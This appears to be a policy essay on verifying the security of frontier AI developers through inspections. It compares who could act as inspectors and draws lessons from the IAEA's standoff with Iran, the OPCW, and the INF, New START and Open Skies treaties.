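In June 2026 the agency insisted that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement "under any circumstances", according to Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026). On 22 June US Vice President JD Vance said that Iran would let inspectors return, but the next day Baqaei said there were no plans for them to visit the bombed sites. AFP's *Iran Bars UN Nuclear Inspectors From Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported that Iran's reason was the lack of an agreed inspection protocol. In August Eslami demanded an approved protocol for inspections under wartime conditions, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster.

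Iran has a reasonable argument for a protocol for inspecting bombed sites. Bombed buildings are dangerous, and the ordinary rules assume that nobody will attack while inspectors are inside. An honest report on what survived would also show the United States and Israel what they might want to bomb next. Abbasi-Davani raised the same problem in 2012, when much less was at stake. A protocol could perhaps delay some details or limit who receives them, but the agency could not report that the uranium was intact without also telling the attackers.

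Grossi told the Security Council in October that granting access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). Iran replied in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while President Trump was threatening further attacks. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to ensure that nobody "disclosed, misused or exploited" what the agency knew. Inspectors are among the few foreigners who might have such information to sell.

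The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr. On 29 November Eslami added another condition, saying he would rule out inspections of sites under threat or attack while the agency refused to condemn the strikes (Press TV, 2026, *Iran's nuclear chief*).

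A condemnation might be fair, but it would not protect Iran's secrets. Fear of leaks cannot fully explain Iran's position. Iran may also be using access as a bargaining chip, or hiding what happened to its uranium. In early December there was still no public sign of an agreed protocol.

### Why a denial does not help

An attack on an inspected site is poor evidence that inspectors leaked anything. Suppose Iran initially thought there was a 10% chance that inspection data was reaching its enemies. Suppose also that they had a 90% chance of finding and bombing a plant without the data, and a 95% chance with it. After a bombing, the probability of a leak would be

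$$\frac{0.1\times0.95}{0.1\times0.95+0.9\times0.9}\approx0.105$$

These numbers are invented, but the suspicion should hardly change if the attacker has good intelligence of its own. A denial shouldn't change it much either, because a guilty agency would also issue one.

The attack may still change Iran's decision, because Iran now has a better idea of how much harm a leak could do. If cooperating with inspectors has a benefit of 1 and a leak would do harm of 5, a 10% risk of a leak means an expected harm of 0.5, and Iran should admit them. If the war makes Iran raise its estimate of the harm to 20, the expected harm is about 2, and it should refuse. Iran could therefore end inspections even though nobody had learned anything new about the inspectors' honesty.

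This could easily happen between the United States and China. Suppose someone steals a model from an American developer three months after Chinese inspectors visit. Investigators might take a year to identify the thief, or never succeed, and China would deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty. Even if criminals had used a stolen password that no inspector ever saw, the American government would struggle to justify inviting the inspectors back. A third country that wanted to wreck the agreement could time a theft to make the inspectors look guilty.

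The two governments should agree before the first visit on how to respond to a theft, including who would investigate, what records the inspectorate would have to hand over, and which checks would continue during the investigation. Iran and the agency had no such protocol for bombed sites, and have been arguing about one while Iran faces the threat of more bombing.

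## Choosing who carries out the inspection

Iran's dispute is with an international agency, but states can choose other kinds of inspector. The United States and China could each send their own officials, hand the work to an international inspectorate, or bring in experts from third countries that both accept. Or each could have domestic auditors inspect its developers and let the other country check the auditors' work. The choice affects how much the rival learns, whether it believes the findings, how skilled and quick the inspectors are, and who else learns the developers' secrets.

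### Sending the rival's own officials

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors about 47% of the time. Many of the bilateral treaties were between Washington and Moscow, so the 95% figure partly reflects how those two governments operate.

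Governments usually send their own citizens as inspectors, and they have good reasons to. A government trusts people it trained and can question in person, and it hears their findings as soon as they return. The INF Treaty of 1987 required inspectors to be citizens of the state that sent them. The inspecting government learns everything its inspectors learn, but the host can treat every visitor as a possible spy without insulting anyone, and no third party needs to hold the host's secrets.

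### Rules on nationality, refusal and observers

The Chemical Weapons Convention takes the opposite approach in its challenge inspections, which a state can request at short notice at any site where it suspects a violation. Part X of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* bars nationals of the requesting state and the inspected state from joining the team. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, picks the members from a list drawn as widely as possible from around the world.

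The requesting state may still send an observer, who can be one of its own nationals. The host can refuse the observer, but the final report will record the refusal. The host also decides how much of the site the observer sees, but the observer may talk to the requesting state's embassy throughout the visit, and the team must keep the observer informed of its findings. At an AI developer, an observer who never left the reception area could learn from the team that nobody monitors the backup servers, and could phone the embassy about it before the developer had fixed the problem. An AI agreement that copied the rule excluding nationals would also need to change the observer's rights, perhaps by letting the observer watch the procedure but not hear about specific weaknesses.

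The written reports would create a similar difficulty. A preliminary report goes to both states and to the OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 members. The host can ask the inspectorate to withhold confidential information "not related to chemical weapons", and the inspectorate keeps the detailed evidence in its own files. A similar rule on withholding unrelated information would not protect an AI developer's security weaknesses, because they are the subject of the report.

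Hosts can also refuse individual inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency proposes each inspector by name and nationality, and under its standard agreement the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's board can take up the matter. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, and the agency's head said this removed about a third of its most experienced inspectors working on Iran. A host that can veto suspected spies can also exclude the inspectors most likely to notice cheating.

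The Chemical Weapons Convention limits abuse of the right to refuse inspectors by barring a host from rejecting team members once it knows an inspection is coming. An AI agreement should probably also cap the number of refusals, because only a few dozen people might be qualified and a host could exclude most of the good ones without giving a reason.

Third-country experts avoid some of these problems, provided both sides can agree on the countries. The Korean War armistice created a commission of Swedes, Swiss, Poles and Czechoslovaks to check that neither side brought in reinforcements. The American-led command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and its opponents nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. Each side had therefore chosen "neutral" members friendly to it, which gave both sides grounds to doubt the commission's findings. The Americans complained that the communist members blocked real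 inspection in the North, and South Korea accused them of spying in the South. In 1956 the Americans made the inspection teams leave the South.

### The car outside the inspectorate

Even a neutral inspectorate would have to keep its files safe. On 10 April 2018, four Russians with diplomatic passports landed in Amsterdam, where someone from the Russian embassy met them. They hired a car and filled the boot with equipment for breaking into wireless networks, including an antenna hidden under a coat. On 13 April they parked at a hotel beside the OPCW's headquarters, with the antenna facing the building. Dutch military intelligence caught them and put them on a flight to Moscow that day.

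The OPCW was then studying the nerve agent that had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent living in England, and preparing to investigate a reported chemical attack in Syria, Russia's ally. The four men had train tickets to Switzerland, where a laboratory at Spiez analyses samples for the OPCW. The day after the Dutch expelled them, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly quoted what he said were the laboratory's confidential results, but how he got them is still not public.

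The Dutch government identified the men as military intelligence officers and published photographs of their passports and equipment, along with a taxi receipt for a ride from near a Russian military intelligence base to the airport in Moscow. Russia called the trip routine. The Dutch evidence is much stronger than anything Iran has produced against the nuclear agency, though it shows only an attempted break-in.

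Nobody had to recruit an inspector for this operation, so strict rules about inspectors' loyalty would not have stopped it. An AI inspectorate would be an even better target, because its files might contain network maps and lists of weaknesses for every major developer. A spy service that could not get into any of those companies might get into the inspectorate's office instead, even if its country had never signed the agreement.

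International staff promise not to take instructions from governments, but some keep other loyalties, and the problem isn't limited to experts on loan, like UNSCOM's. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who became a UN under-secretary-general in 1973, followed Moscow's orders in the job and later spied for the CIA as well. A host country that checked his nationality would have had reason to suspect ties to Moscow, but not to the CIA.

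### Splitting the files and mixing the teams

Defenders of an international inspectorate can reply that it need not store all its information in one building. Inspectors could leave their detailed notes at the developer's site, in a safe sealed by both sides, and take home only their conclusions. The International Atomic Energy Agency already reads some sensitive design documents in the host country for this reason.

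Suppose the inspectorate covers ten developers, and thieves have a 5% chance each year of opening any one store of notes. If it keeps ten separate stores, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing at least one is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx0.40$$

If ten developers each store their own inspection notes, and each store has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, thieves get half a set a year on average. A single archive with the same 5% risk has the same average loss, but a theft would take all ten sets at once. The archive would also attract more thieves. If that raised its risk to 15%, the average loss would triple to one and a half sets a year. Separate stores are worse only if the developers guard them much less well than the inspectorate would guard its archive. That is possible, since a developer with weak security may also protect its notes poorly.

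Mixed teams guard against a different danger, a lone inspector working for a spy service. If an American, a Chinese and a Brazilian inspector must open a file together, each can see what the others copy, which can reduce secret copying but does little about what they remember. It also exposes the file to three governments, so it can increase the number of people worth recruiting.

Argentina and Brazil have used a similar arrangement since the early 1990s. Their joint nuclear agency, ABACC, which both governments control, sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Many of the inspectors otherwise work for their own country's nuclear organisations. Each country gets findings from its own nationals, and the arrangement limits who else sees them. However, Argentina and Brazil had largely reconciled before they set it up, and the United States and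 China would start from much deeper suspicion.

### Proposals for an AI inspectorate

Daley imagines a jointly governed secretariat for the United States and China. It would receive narrowly defined records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access to a site when something looked wrong. Sensitive technical assessments would go to a panel of experts with security clearances or the trust of both sides. Daley writes that "trust the inspector" is "not a security architecture", so he wants the inspected state to be able to check for itself what the secretariat collected, kept and passed on. However, his secretariat would look for undeclared training runs, so it would need to see far less of a developer's defences than a security inspectorate would.

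In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a global agency to monitor how states regulate their own developers. States that stayed out would lose access to the best chips. The agency would grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes and eventually try out data centre inspections. That origin would make the agency less acceptable to China, because the United States, Singapore, the EU and several American allies founded the network. Singapore is probably the only founder that China might accept as a neutral source of inspectors.

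Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when it detected something unusual. Certain anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, because states are often reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful protector. The researchers also argue that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

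Continuous monitoring is better suited to tracking chips than to checking security. To watch a developer's defences all year, an inspectorate would need a permanent connection to the developer's logs. Anyone who broke into the inspectorate might then see those logs too, or even find a way into the developer's systems. An inspectorate that needed dozens of governments to approve a new inspection method could also be too slow. By the proposal's own estimate, AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months, so its methods could easily be a generation behind.

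Twenty-one countries and the EU called for international oversight in September 2026, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). But an agency that satisfies them will share its results with more countries than a bilateral body would, and the United States and China have the most to lose from this wider sharing.

### Auditors at home, checked from abroad

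Domestic auditors would keep the most dangerous details inside the country. They could start quickly, visit often, and hold security clearances that no foreign inspector could get. The rival would receive a summary and the right to check how the auditors reached it.

China has accepted this sort of check in another field. For more than a decade it refused to let the American audit regulator examine the working papers of Chinese accountants, partly on grounds of national security. Congress then threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges, and in August 2022 the two governments reached a deal. American officials spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining the files of two accounting firms, and found serious faults in seven of the eight audits they reviewed. But two weeks before the deal, five large state-controlled companies, including PetroChina, had announced that they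 would leave the New York Stock Exchange. If they left to avoid scrutiny, as some analysts suspected, the companies with the most sensitive files escaped inspection, and AI developers must not be able to do the same.

An accountant's file is also easier to check than a security auditor's. The rival can see from the file whether the security auditor followed the method and recorded enough evidence, but not whether a government quietly asked for a server to be left off the list. The rival could ask to repeat a few of the tests itself, which would catch more cheating but would also bring some foreign inspectors back into the building.

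Beijing would have particular reason to doubt the emerging American auditing system. The companies that have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026 made that promise to a White House task force chaired, Stan reports, by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July that industry pay for a standards body under federal supervision. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body would reportedly certify outside auditors, but nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke its rules. A Chinese official might reasonably see auditors who are paid by the developers, certified by the developers' own association, and answerable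 to a process under America's top intelligence official. That may be good enough for an American audience, but a rival would need a better guarantee.

### Who knows enough to inspect a frontier laboratory?

The people best able to find weaknesses in an AI developer's security mostly work for its competitors, large cloud companies or intelligence agencies. Belfield expected developers to need help from their own country's intelligence agencies to reach the highest levels of security. If so, an inspector may need a background in intelligence to judge whether a developer has reached those levels.

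Competitors have the skill to carry out inspections. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic briefly opened their models to each other for safety tests, which OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* called a rare collaboration. Anthropic later cut off a different OpenAI team's access, saying it had broken the terms of use, though OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba thought this was unrelated to the tests.

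OpenAI and Anthropic tried to formalize their testing of each other's models in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported this in September. *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, 华尔街见闻's Chinese summary of that report, says the companies' lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement under which each would test the other's released models through the ordinary developer API. Unreleased models were off limits, and each company promised not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) says the talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped the idea "for unknown reasons".

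Ehsan guesses that testing shows a rival what a model can do and where it fails, and perhaps provides enough of its answers to train a cheaper imitation. A written warning from a competitor would also be awkward in court if the company released the model anyway. The legal risk seems the more plausible explanation for this deal, because any paying customer could already probe the released models. But the companies may just have been busy. The episode is better evidence of how little access rivals considered offering, even with contracts and courts to protect them. Neither company proposed giving the other access to its unreleased models, let alone its networks. Fortune reported that Elon Musk has since suggested that competing laboratories review each other's models before release. That would reveal more than the abandoned deal would have, but much less than a security inspection.

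An independent inspectorate would have to hire these people away. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers working on advanced AI at $500,000 to $3 million. Fifty inspectors at the engineers' rates would cost $25 million to $150 million a year, which two governments could easily afford. Persuading an international body to pay its inspectors many times what its director earns might be harder. However, an inspection needs more security specialists than engineers who build models, and the specialists may cost less.

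The OPCW generally limits staff to seven years, which drives away expertise. At an AI inspectorate, the same limit would also put people who knew every major developer's weaknesses on the job market, where many employers would be those developers' competitors. Letting inspectors serve longer and paying them to wait before taking an industry job would help with both problems.

AI could cover part of the shortage, judging by the OpenAI models' success against the Zero Energy test network. But an inspectorate that used a company's model over the internet would be sending its notes to that company, which might be the one under inspection or its closest competitor. The inspectorate could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, but that model would be weaker. People would still have to interview staff and decide what the results meant.

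### A decision table

In an agreement between only the United States and China, an international inspectorate would create another set of files to steal, and neither side would trust its findings as much as its own. It would be better to start with domestic auditors, who would do the detailed work and keep the findings in their own country. A small joint team that included the rival's nationals would then repeat tests of its choice. The rival would learn something from those tests, so the host should choose this arrangement only if it can accept that leak. If many countries joined, mutual visits would become unmanageable and the case for a permanent inspectorate would be much stronger. The ratings below are judgements based on the assumption that all four kinds of inspector get the same access.

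| Who inspects | What the rival learns | How far it trusts the answer | Skill | Speed | Who else gains access | Choose it when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's own officials | Everything its inspectors see | Most | High, but often from intelligence agencies | Fast once both sides agree on names | Nobody by design | Few states take part and the host can fix or hide what matters |
| An international inspectorate | Its conclusions, plus anything spies or observers obtain | Fairly far, if the rival helps govern it | Uneven until pay improves | Slow to set up, then fairly fast | Its staff, member states and anyone who breaks in | Many states take part and detailed notes can stay at the site |
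| Third-country experts | The agreed report, plus any leaks | Depends on the countries | Limited by the small pool both sides accept | Slow if each visit needs a new team | The experts' governments | The dispute is narrow and both sides already trust the same people |
| Domestic auditors whose work the rival checks | A summary and the files or tests it samples | Least, unless it can repeat tests | High, with access to cleared specialists | Fastest | The auditors and their own government | Findings would be dangerous to export and the rival can accept some doubt |

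## Setting limits between rivals: the INF Treaty, New START and Open Skies

If two rivals send their own nationals to inspect each other's AI developers, they will need rules about where the inspectors may go, what they may carry and what they may take home. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, wrote such rules into three agreements. Each side's inspectors visited the other's missile factories and submarine bases and photographed its territory from the air. Both sides mostly kept to the rules for years, even though they didn't trust each other much.

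### Watching the gates of two missile factories

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By then, American negotiators had dropped their demand for inspections anywhere at any time, so the treaty tied each inspection to a declared place and purpose.

*INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an American official history, describes the INF Treaty's most unusual inspections. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's factories, day and night, for up to 13 years. The Americans watched a missile plant at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, and the Soviets watched a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. Both groups could patrol the perimeter, but neither could go inside.

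The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages looked alike, but the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. American inspectors could therefore tell the missiles apart by measuring the second stage, without learning how the Soviets built either missile.

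The Soviets had to declare any shipment large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile. The Americans could then weigh it, measure it and X-ray it. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened and look at the missile inside, though they couldn't take it out. Eight looks may sound too few, but a country that wants a useful secret force has to hide more than one missile. Suppose a plant shipped 80 missiles a year and ten of them were banned. The chance that eight random looks would find at least one is

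$$1-\frac{\binom{70}{8}}{\binom{80}{8}}\approx0.67$$

Other teams of up to ten inspectors made short visits to missile bases. They gave at least 16 hours' notice of their arrival, but named the base only after landing. The host then had nine hours to get them there, and the team had 24 hours to inspect it. They could look inside any building or container big enough to hold the smallest item the treaty covered, but could examine anything smaller only from outside.

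The treaty also limited what the inspectors could bring and record. Escorts examined the inspectors' equipment at the airport and could impound anything unrelated to the inspection. On base visits, the escorts took any photographs, using the inspectors' instant cameras, and each side kept a print. Inspectors could telephone their embassy, but over a line that the host provided and could presumably tap.

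In *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greco (1991) pointed out that a host could reject any proposed factory monitor but needed a specific reason to exclude someone from the shorter visits. He added that the United States had refused more intrusive checks of missile production, citing national security.

The secrecy rule for inspectors protected the host less than it seemed to. Inspectors promised never to disclose what they had learned without permission, but that permission came from their own government, so they could tell their own intelligence service everything.

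### The missile that could not leave

CargoScan, the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, caused the most serious dispute. Lifflander (2015), a former American inspector there, recalls the dispute in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*. In February 1990 the Americans declared the machine ready. The Soviets disagreed, partly because they feared its powerful X-rays might affect the missiles' solid fuel or reveal details of their design. They also raised concerns about how the Americans would store the magnetic tapes.

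On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. The two sides guarded it together for more than a week while their governments argued. According to Lifflander, Soviet guards put their rifles on the floor and inspectors tossed a foam football around. On 9 March the Soviets opened the canister. The inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, so it appeared to be an SS-25. The Soviets then shipped it without a scan, followed by two more missiles.

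US Secretary of State James Baker protested. Experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to how the machine worked, and scanning began before the end of the month.

The Soviets had a legitimate concern, because a machine that can measure a missile through its canister may record much more than its length. A program that lists the software on an AI developer's computers would raise the same problem, since it could confirm that the developer had installed security updates but also show an attacker what else was running. The flashlights revealed less than the X-ray would have and were still enough to answer the question. But the two sides did not settle how the machine would work until the treaty had been in force for 21 months. An AI agreement should settle such questions before the first visit.

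The INF inspections ended in 2001, although Americans stayed at Votkinsk until 2009 under START I, a treaty on longer-range missiles. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that Russia later cheated on the INF Treaty by deploying a banned missile. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. A different company had developed the banned missile, so inspectors would probably have missed it even if they had still been at Votkinsk's gate.

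### Counting warheads under covers

New START took effect in 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. START I had assumed that every missile of a given type carried the same number of warheads. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that this exaggerated the totals. In July 2009, the United States had more than 5,900 warheads under the old rules, while the Pentagon put the number below 2,200. New START counted the warheads actually on the missiles, so inspectors had to look at them.

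New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year and reduced the types of inspection from nine to two. Up to ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers. The other eight were Type Two, at places such as storage and repair sites. Each country drew its teams of up to ten from a list of no more than 300 inspectors, which the other side had reviewed. A team gave at least 32 hours' notice and named the site it wanted to inspect after landing at an agreed airport. The host then had to stop moving the relevant weapons in or out of that site.

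At a missile base, the escorts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The host could cover each warhead separately to hide its shape, as long as the inspectors could still count the warheads. If the host said one of the covered objects wasn't nuclear, the inspectors could check with an approved radiation detector. They could also read the missile's serial number and compare it with the records the two sides exchanged, but the escorts decided where the inspectors stood to read it.

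These arrangements gave the inspecting state a good answer while revealing little about warhead design. The inspectors would still have noticed other things, such as how a base operated and how well its staff did their jobs.

### How the inspections ended

Both countries halted inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, after carrying out 328, and never resumed them. In 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) records. In August 2022 Russia refused to readmit American inspectors, arguing that the Americans would have an unfair advantage because sanctions made it hard for Russian inspectors to get visas and flights.

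President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. Ukrainian drones had struck Russian bomber bases in December 2022, and Putin accused the West of helping with the strikes while also asking to inspect such bases. An inspector could have reported how many bombers had survived, and Iran later raised the same problem about its bombed nuclear sites. But Russia had refused to readmit inspectors four months before the strikes, so they can't explain the original refusal. Putin was also using the treaty to pressure Washington over the war.

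Russia said it would continue to observe the limits on warheads. The United States cancelled Russian inspectors' visas and stopped sharing some of its own data. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year after the treaty ended, but not to resume inspections. New START expired on 5 February 2026, and by early December no agreement that included inspections seemed to have replaced it. The two countries were again relying on national technical means.

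### Photographing a rival from the air

Open Skies allowed much broader observation but controlled the cameras more tightly. Under the *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), which governments signed in 1992, members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and photograph it. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, and Russia and Belarus together had to accept the same number. In the first round of flights, the United States could make eight over Russia and Belarus, and they could make four over the United States. Russia and Belarus used most of their other flights on America's allies.

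Under the Open Skies Treaty, the visiting state gives at least 72 hours' notice. After its team arrives, it submits a route at least 24 hours before the flight, and the host has four hours to accept it or propose changes for reasons such as safety. The host can't put any part of its territory off limits. The plane may not circle over one place or cross its own path without permission.

The Open Skies Treaty limits ordinary cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, so two objects closer together than that blur into one. The limit is 50 centimetres for infrared sensors and three metres for radar. A camera captures more detail from lower down, so each aircraft has a minimum height for each sensor. Members may only use sensors that are commercially available to all of them, which prevents a state from bringing secret equipment.

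Every Open Skies member can help certify an aircraft and its sensors before they go into use. The host inspects the plane again when it arrives, and either side can ask for the plane to photograph a test target on the ground. Covers that cannot be removed from inside the plane block the sensors on the way to and from the agreed airfields. Equipment for intercepting radio signals is forbidden. The host sends monitors on the flight, with one at each sensor control station. It can also insist on supplying the plane itself.

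Hiding an antenna in this system would have been much harder than hiding one in the cameras that American technicians reportedly used to eavesdrop through UNSCOM. The host also learns exactly what its visitors recorded, because both sides watch the crew seal the film, can send officials to see it developed, and get copies. Any other member can request copies.

### What Russia learned from the flights

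By 2016, American military leaders were complaining that Russia used the flights to map the United States. Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that digital cameras and later processing gave Russia valuable intelligence on ports, bases and critical infrastructure. The treaty limited the sharpness of the images but not what software could extract from them. In August 2017, a Russian plane flew over Washington, passing the Pentagon and the CIA's headquarters. When the Trump administration announced in May 2020 that it would leave the treaty, it said Russia appeared to be using the images to choose targets for precision weapons.

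Supporters of the treaty replied that Russia could get similar pictures elsewhere. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, pointed out that companies were selling satellite images with a resolution of 25 centimetres, slightly better than the treaty allowed. The availability of these images weakens the complaint a good deal but doesn't fully answer it. BITS (2018), a paper defending the treaty, noted that planes can fly below clouds and choose more flexible routes than satellites. These advantages would help someone planning an attack as well as an honest observer.

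American intelligence agencies presumably knew which sites Russia had photographed, because the United States was entitled to copies of the images. Comparing those copies with commercial images of the same places could have shown how much the flights added. No such comparison seems to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the generals had found a serious leak or a minor one.

Washington also complained about access. It said Russia had limited flights near the Georgian border and over Kaliningrad, Russia's territory between Poland and Lithuania, and had refused a flight over a military exercise. The United States left the treaty in November 2020. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass their images of Russia to Washington. It didn't get the assurances it wanted, and left in December 2021. The treaty restricts how members may use the images, but many of the remaining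 members were American allies and Russia did not trust them to comply. The other members kept the treaty going, although the rivalry between the United States and Russia had been the main reason for it.

### Did anyone spy?

American officials expected some of the Soviet inspectors to be spies. In 1988, ten inspectors came to a plant in San Diego that had once made launch systems for cruise missiles. In the Los Angeles Times' *Increase in Espionage Feared*, an unnamed official predicted, without offering evidence about any of them, that they would be ten of the KGB's best and that FBI agents would be "hanging from the rafters".

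Soviet officials had similar grounds for suspicion. The first two American commanders at Votkinsk had been military attachés in Moscow, a job that involves openly gathering information about the host's armed forces. Their superior, General Roland Lajoie, later took a senior post at the CIA. Scott Ritter, who later proposed UNSCOM's eavesdropping, was on the first American team at the factory. These careers don't show that anyone misused an inspection, because both governments naturally chose people who spoke the other side's language and understood its forces.

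There is no well-known case of an inspector stealing secrets or recruiting an agent under any of these treaties. This is only mildly reassuring, because a government that caught an inspector spying might have quietly sent the person home to protect the treaty, and some spying may have gone undetected.

Strict rules did not stop the two sides from getting to know each other. At Votkinsk, the Americans had to ask a day in advance to leave their compound, and went out with escorts. Yet The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports that relationships formed at the site led to at least half a dozen marriages. Most of the Americans were men, and the Soviet Defence Ministry had hired young women as interpreters. There is no suggestion that any of these couples passed on secrets, but an intelligence service could have used such relationships to recruit someone.

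### Which rules would work at an AI developer?

Many of the rules about people and equipment could work at an AI developer with some changes. The table lists possible adapted rules and their main weaknesses.

| Treaty rule | Possible version for AI security | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Escorts operate the camera | The developer's staff type the commands that inspectors request | An expert can learn a lot from what appears on the screen |
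| All members can certify the sensors | Both states examine the code of any scanning program and keep identical copies | Malicious code is easier to hide than an antenna, and every update needs another check |
| The host can supply the aircraft | The developer supplies the laptops | Inspectors have to trust the developer's machines |
| The host gets copies of the images | The developer keeps a copy of everything that inspectors take away | It can't copy what they remember |
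| Any member can request the images | None, because the findings would spread to more governments | The public would have to trust the two states' conclusions |
| Movement stops once inspectors name a site | The developer stops changing its settings once it receives notice | Proving this may require showing inspectors sensitive logs |

Keeping copies is probably the most useful of these. Investigators who discovered a theft could check whether the thief had used anything in the inspectors' files, and the developer would know what to change after each visit. Advance notice is a bigger problem. A country can't do much to hide a missile silo in 32 hours, but a developer could tighten its access rules in minutes and loosen them again when the inspectors left.

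The treaties offer less help with deciding what to inspect. Inspectors can count a missile's warheads even when they are covered, but they can't measure the quality of a defence by counting. Suppose two developers both require a second person to approve any copy of the model weights. One developer's approver reads each request and sometimes refuses, while the other's approves everything without looking. An inspector who only counted approvals would give both developers the same result. To tell them apart, the inspector would have to read the requests or question the staff, and would learn how to get a false request approved.

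Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe a similar problem in inspecting AI itself, where inspectors must judge whether a capability is dangerous rather than whether a substance is present. Perkovich is more pessimistic about computer security. He thinks states cannot verify limits on their ability to attack command and communication systems, and can at most agree not to attack certain targets or to follow norms of responsible conduct. He was writing about offensive weapons, which a state can hide completely, whereas a developer's defences have at least some visible parts, such as locked rooms and the special hardware that stores encryption keys.

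States could promise to keep model weights in a few named buildings and to cap the number of people who can copy them. An inspector could check both limits without seeing every alarm setting. But a developer could meet both and still defend its buildings badly, so compliance would suggest effort without proving that the weights are secure.

Counting also depends on knowing where to look. INF inspectors could ignore small containers because a missile wouldn't fit in them, but a trillion-parameter model can fit on a pocket-sized drive. Random checks are also less effective at an AI developer, because a thief may need only one neglected computer. In the missile example, eight random checks had a 67% chance of catching a cheat who had hidden ten missiles among 80. If a developer has neglected one of 200 computers that can reach the weights, eight random checks have only a 4% chance of finding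 it.

It would also be hard to copy the arrangement at Votkinsk and watch only what leaves. A missile needs a railcar, but stolen weights can leave in encrypted pieces through the same connection as customers' ordinary traffic. Inspectors at that connection would have to read the customers' data to be sure what was leaving, unless a device could check it and give them only a yes-or-no result.

An AI agreement would also need a plan for its collapse. Open Skies requires six months' notice of withdrawal, but Russia suspended New START within days of Putin's announcement. Each side kept what its inspectors had learned, which did limited harm because counting a missile's warheads doesn't make it easier to shoot down. A rival that left an AI agreement would keep its notes on the developers' defences and might have no reason left to avoid using them. A notice period wouldn't prevent that, but if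 inspections stopped as soon as either state gave notice, developers would have some time to change what the rival had seen while its other obligations still applied.

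## Planning access so that secrets stay covered: lessons from chemical weapons inspections

New START's negotiators knew what kinds of base inspectors would visit, so they could agree in advance on what the host might cover there. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 needed a more general rule, because its challenge inspections can take place anywhere, including a military laboratory or a private factory, and the negotiators couldn't list every secret such places might hold. They chose managed access, under which the host may cover or withhold sensitive things but must offer the inspectors other ways to resolve their concern.

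AI developers have many secrets unrelated to security, and managed access could protect most of them, but it is much less useful for protecting secrets about their defences.

### Five days from notice to entry

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the part of the convention's annex that governs these visits, sets a deadline for almost every step. The accusing state sends the OPCW a request that names the country and type of site and explains the suspicion. The OPCW's Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires the votes of three-quarters of all its members. Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law, points out in his chapter of *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Thakur and Haru, 2006) that members who stay away therefore help the inspection go ahead.

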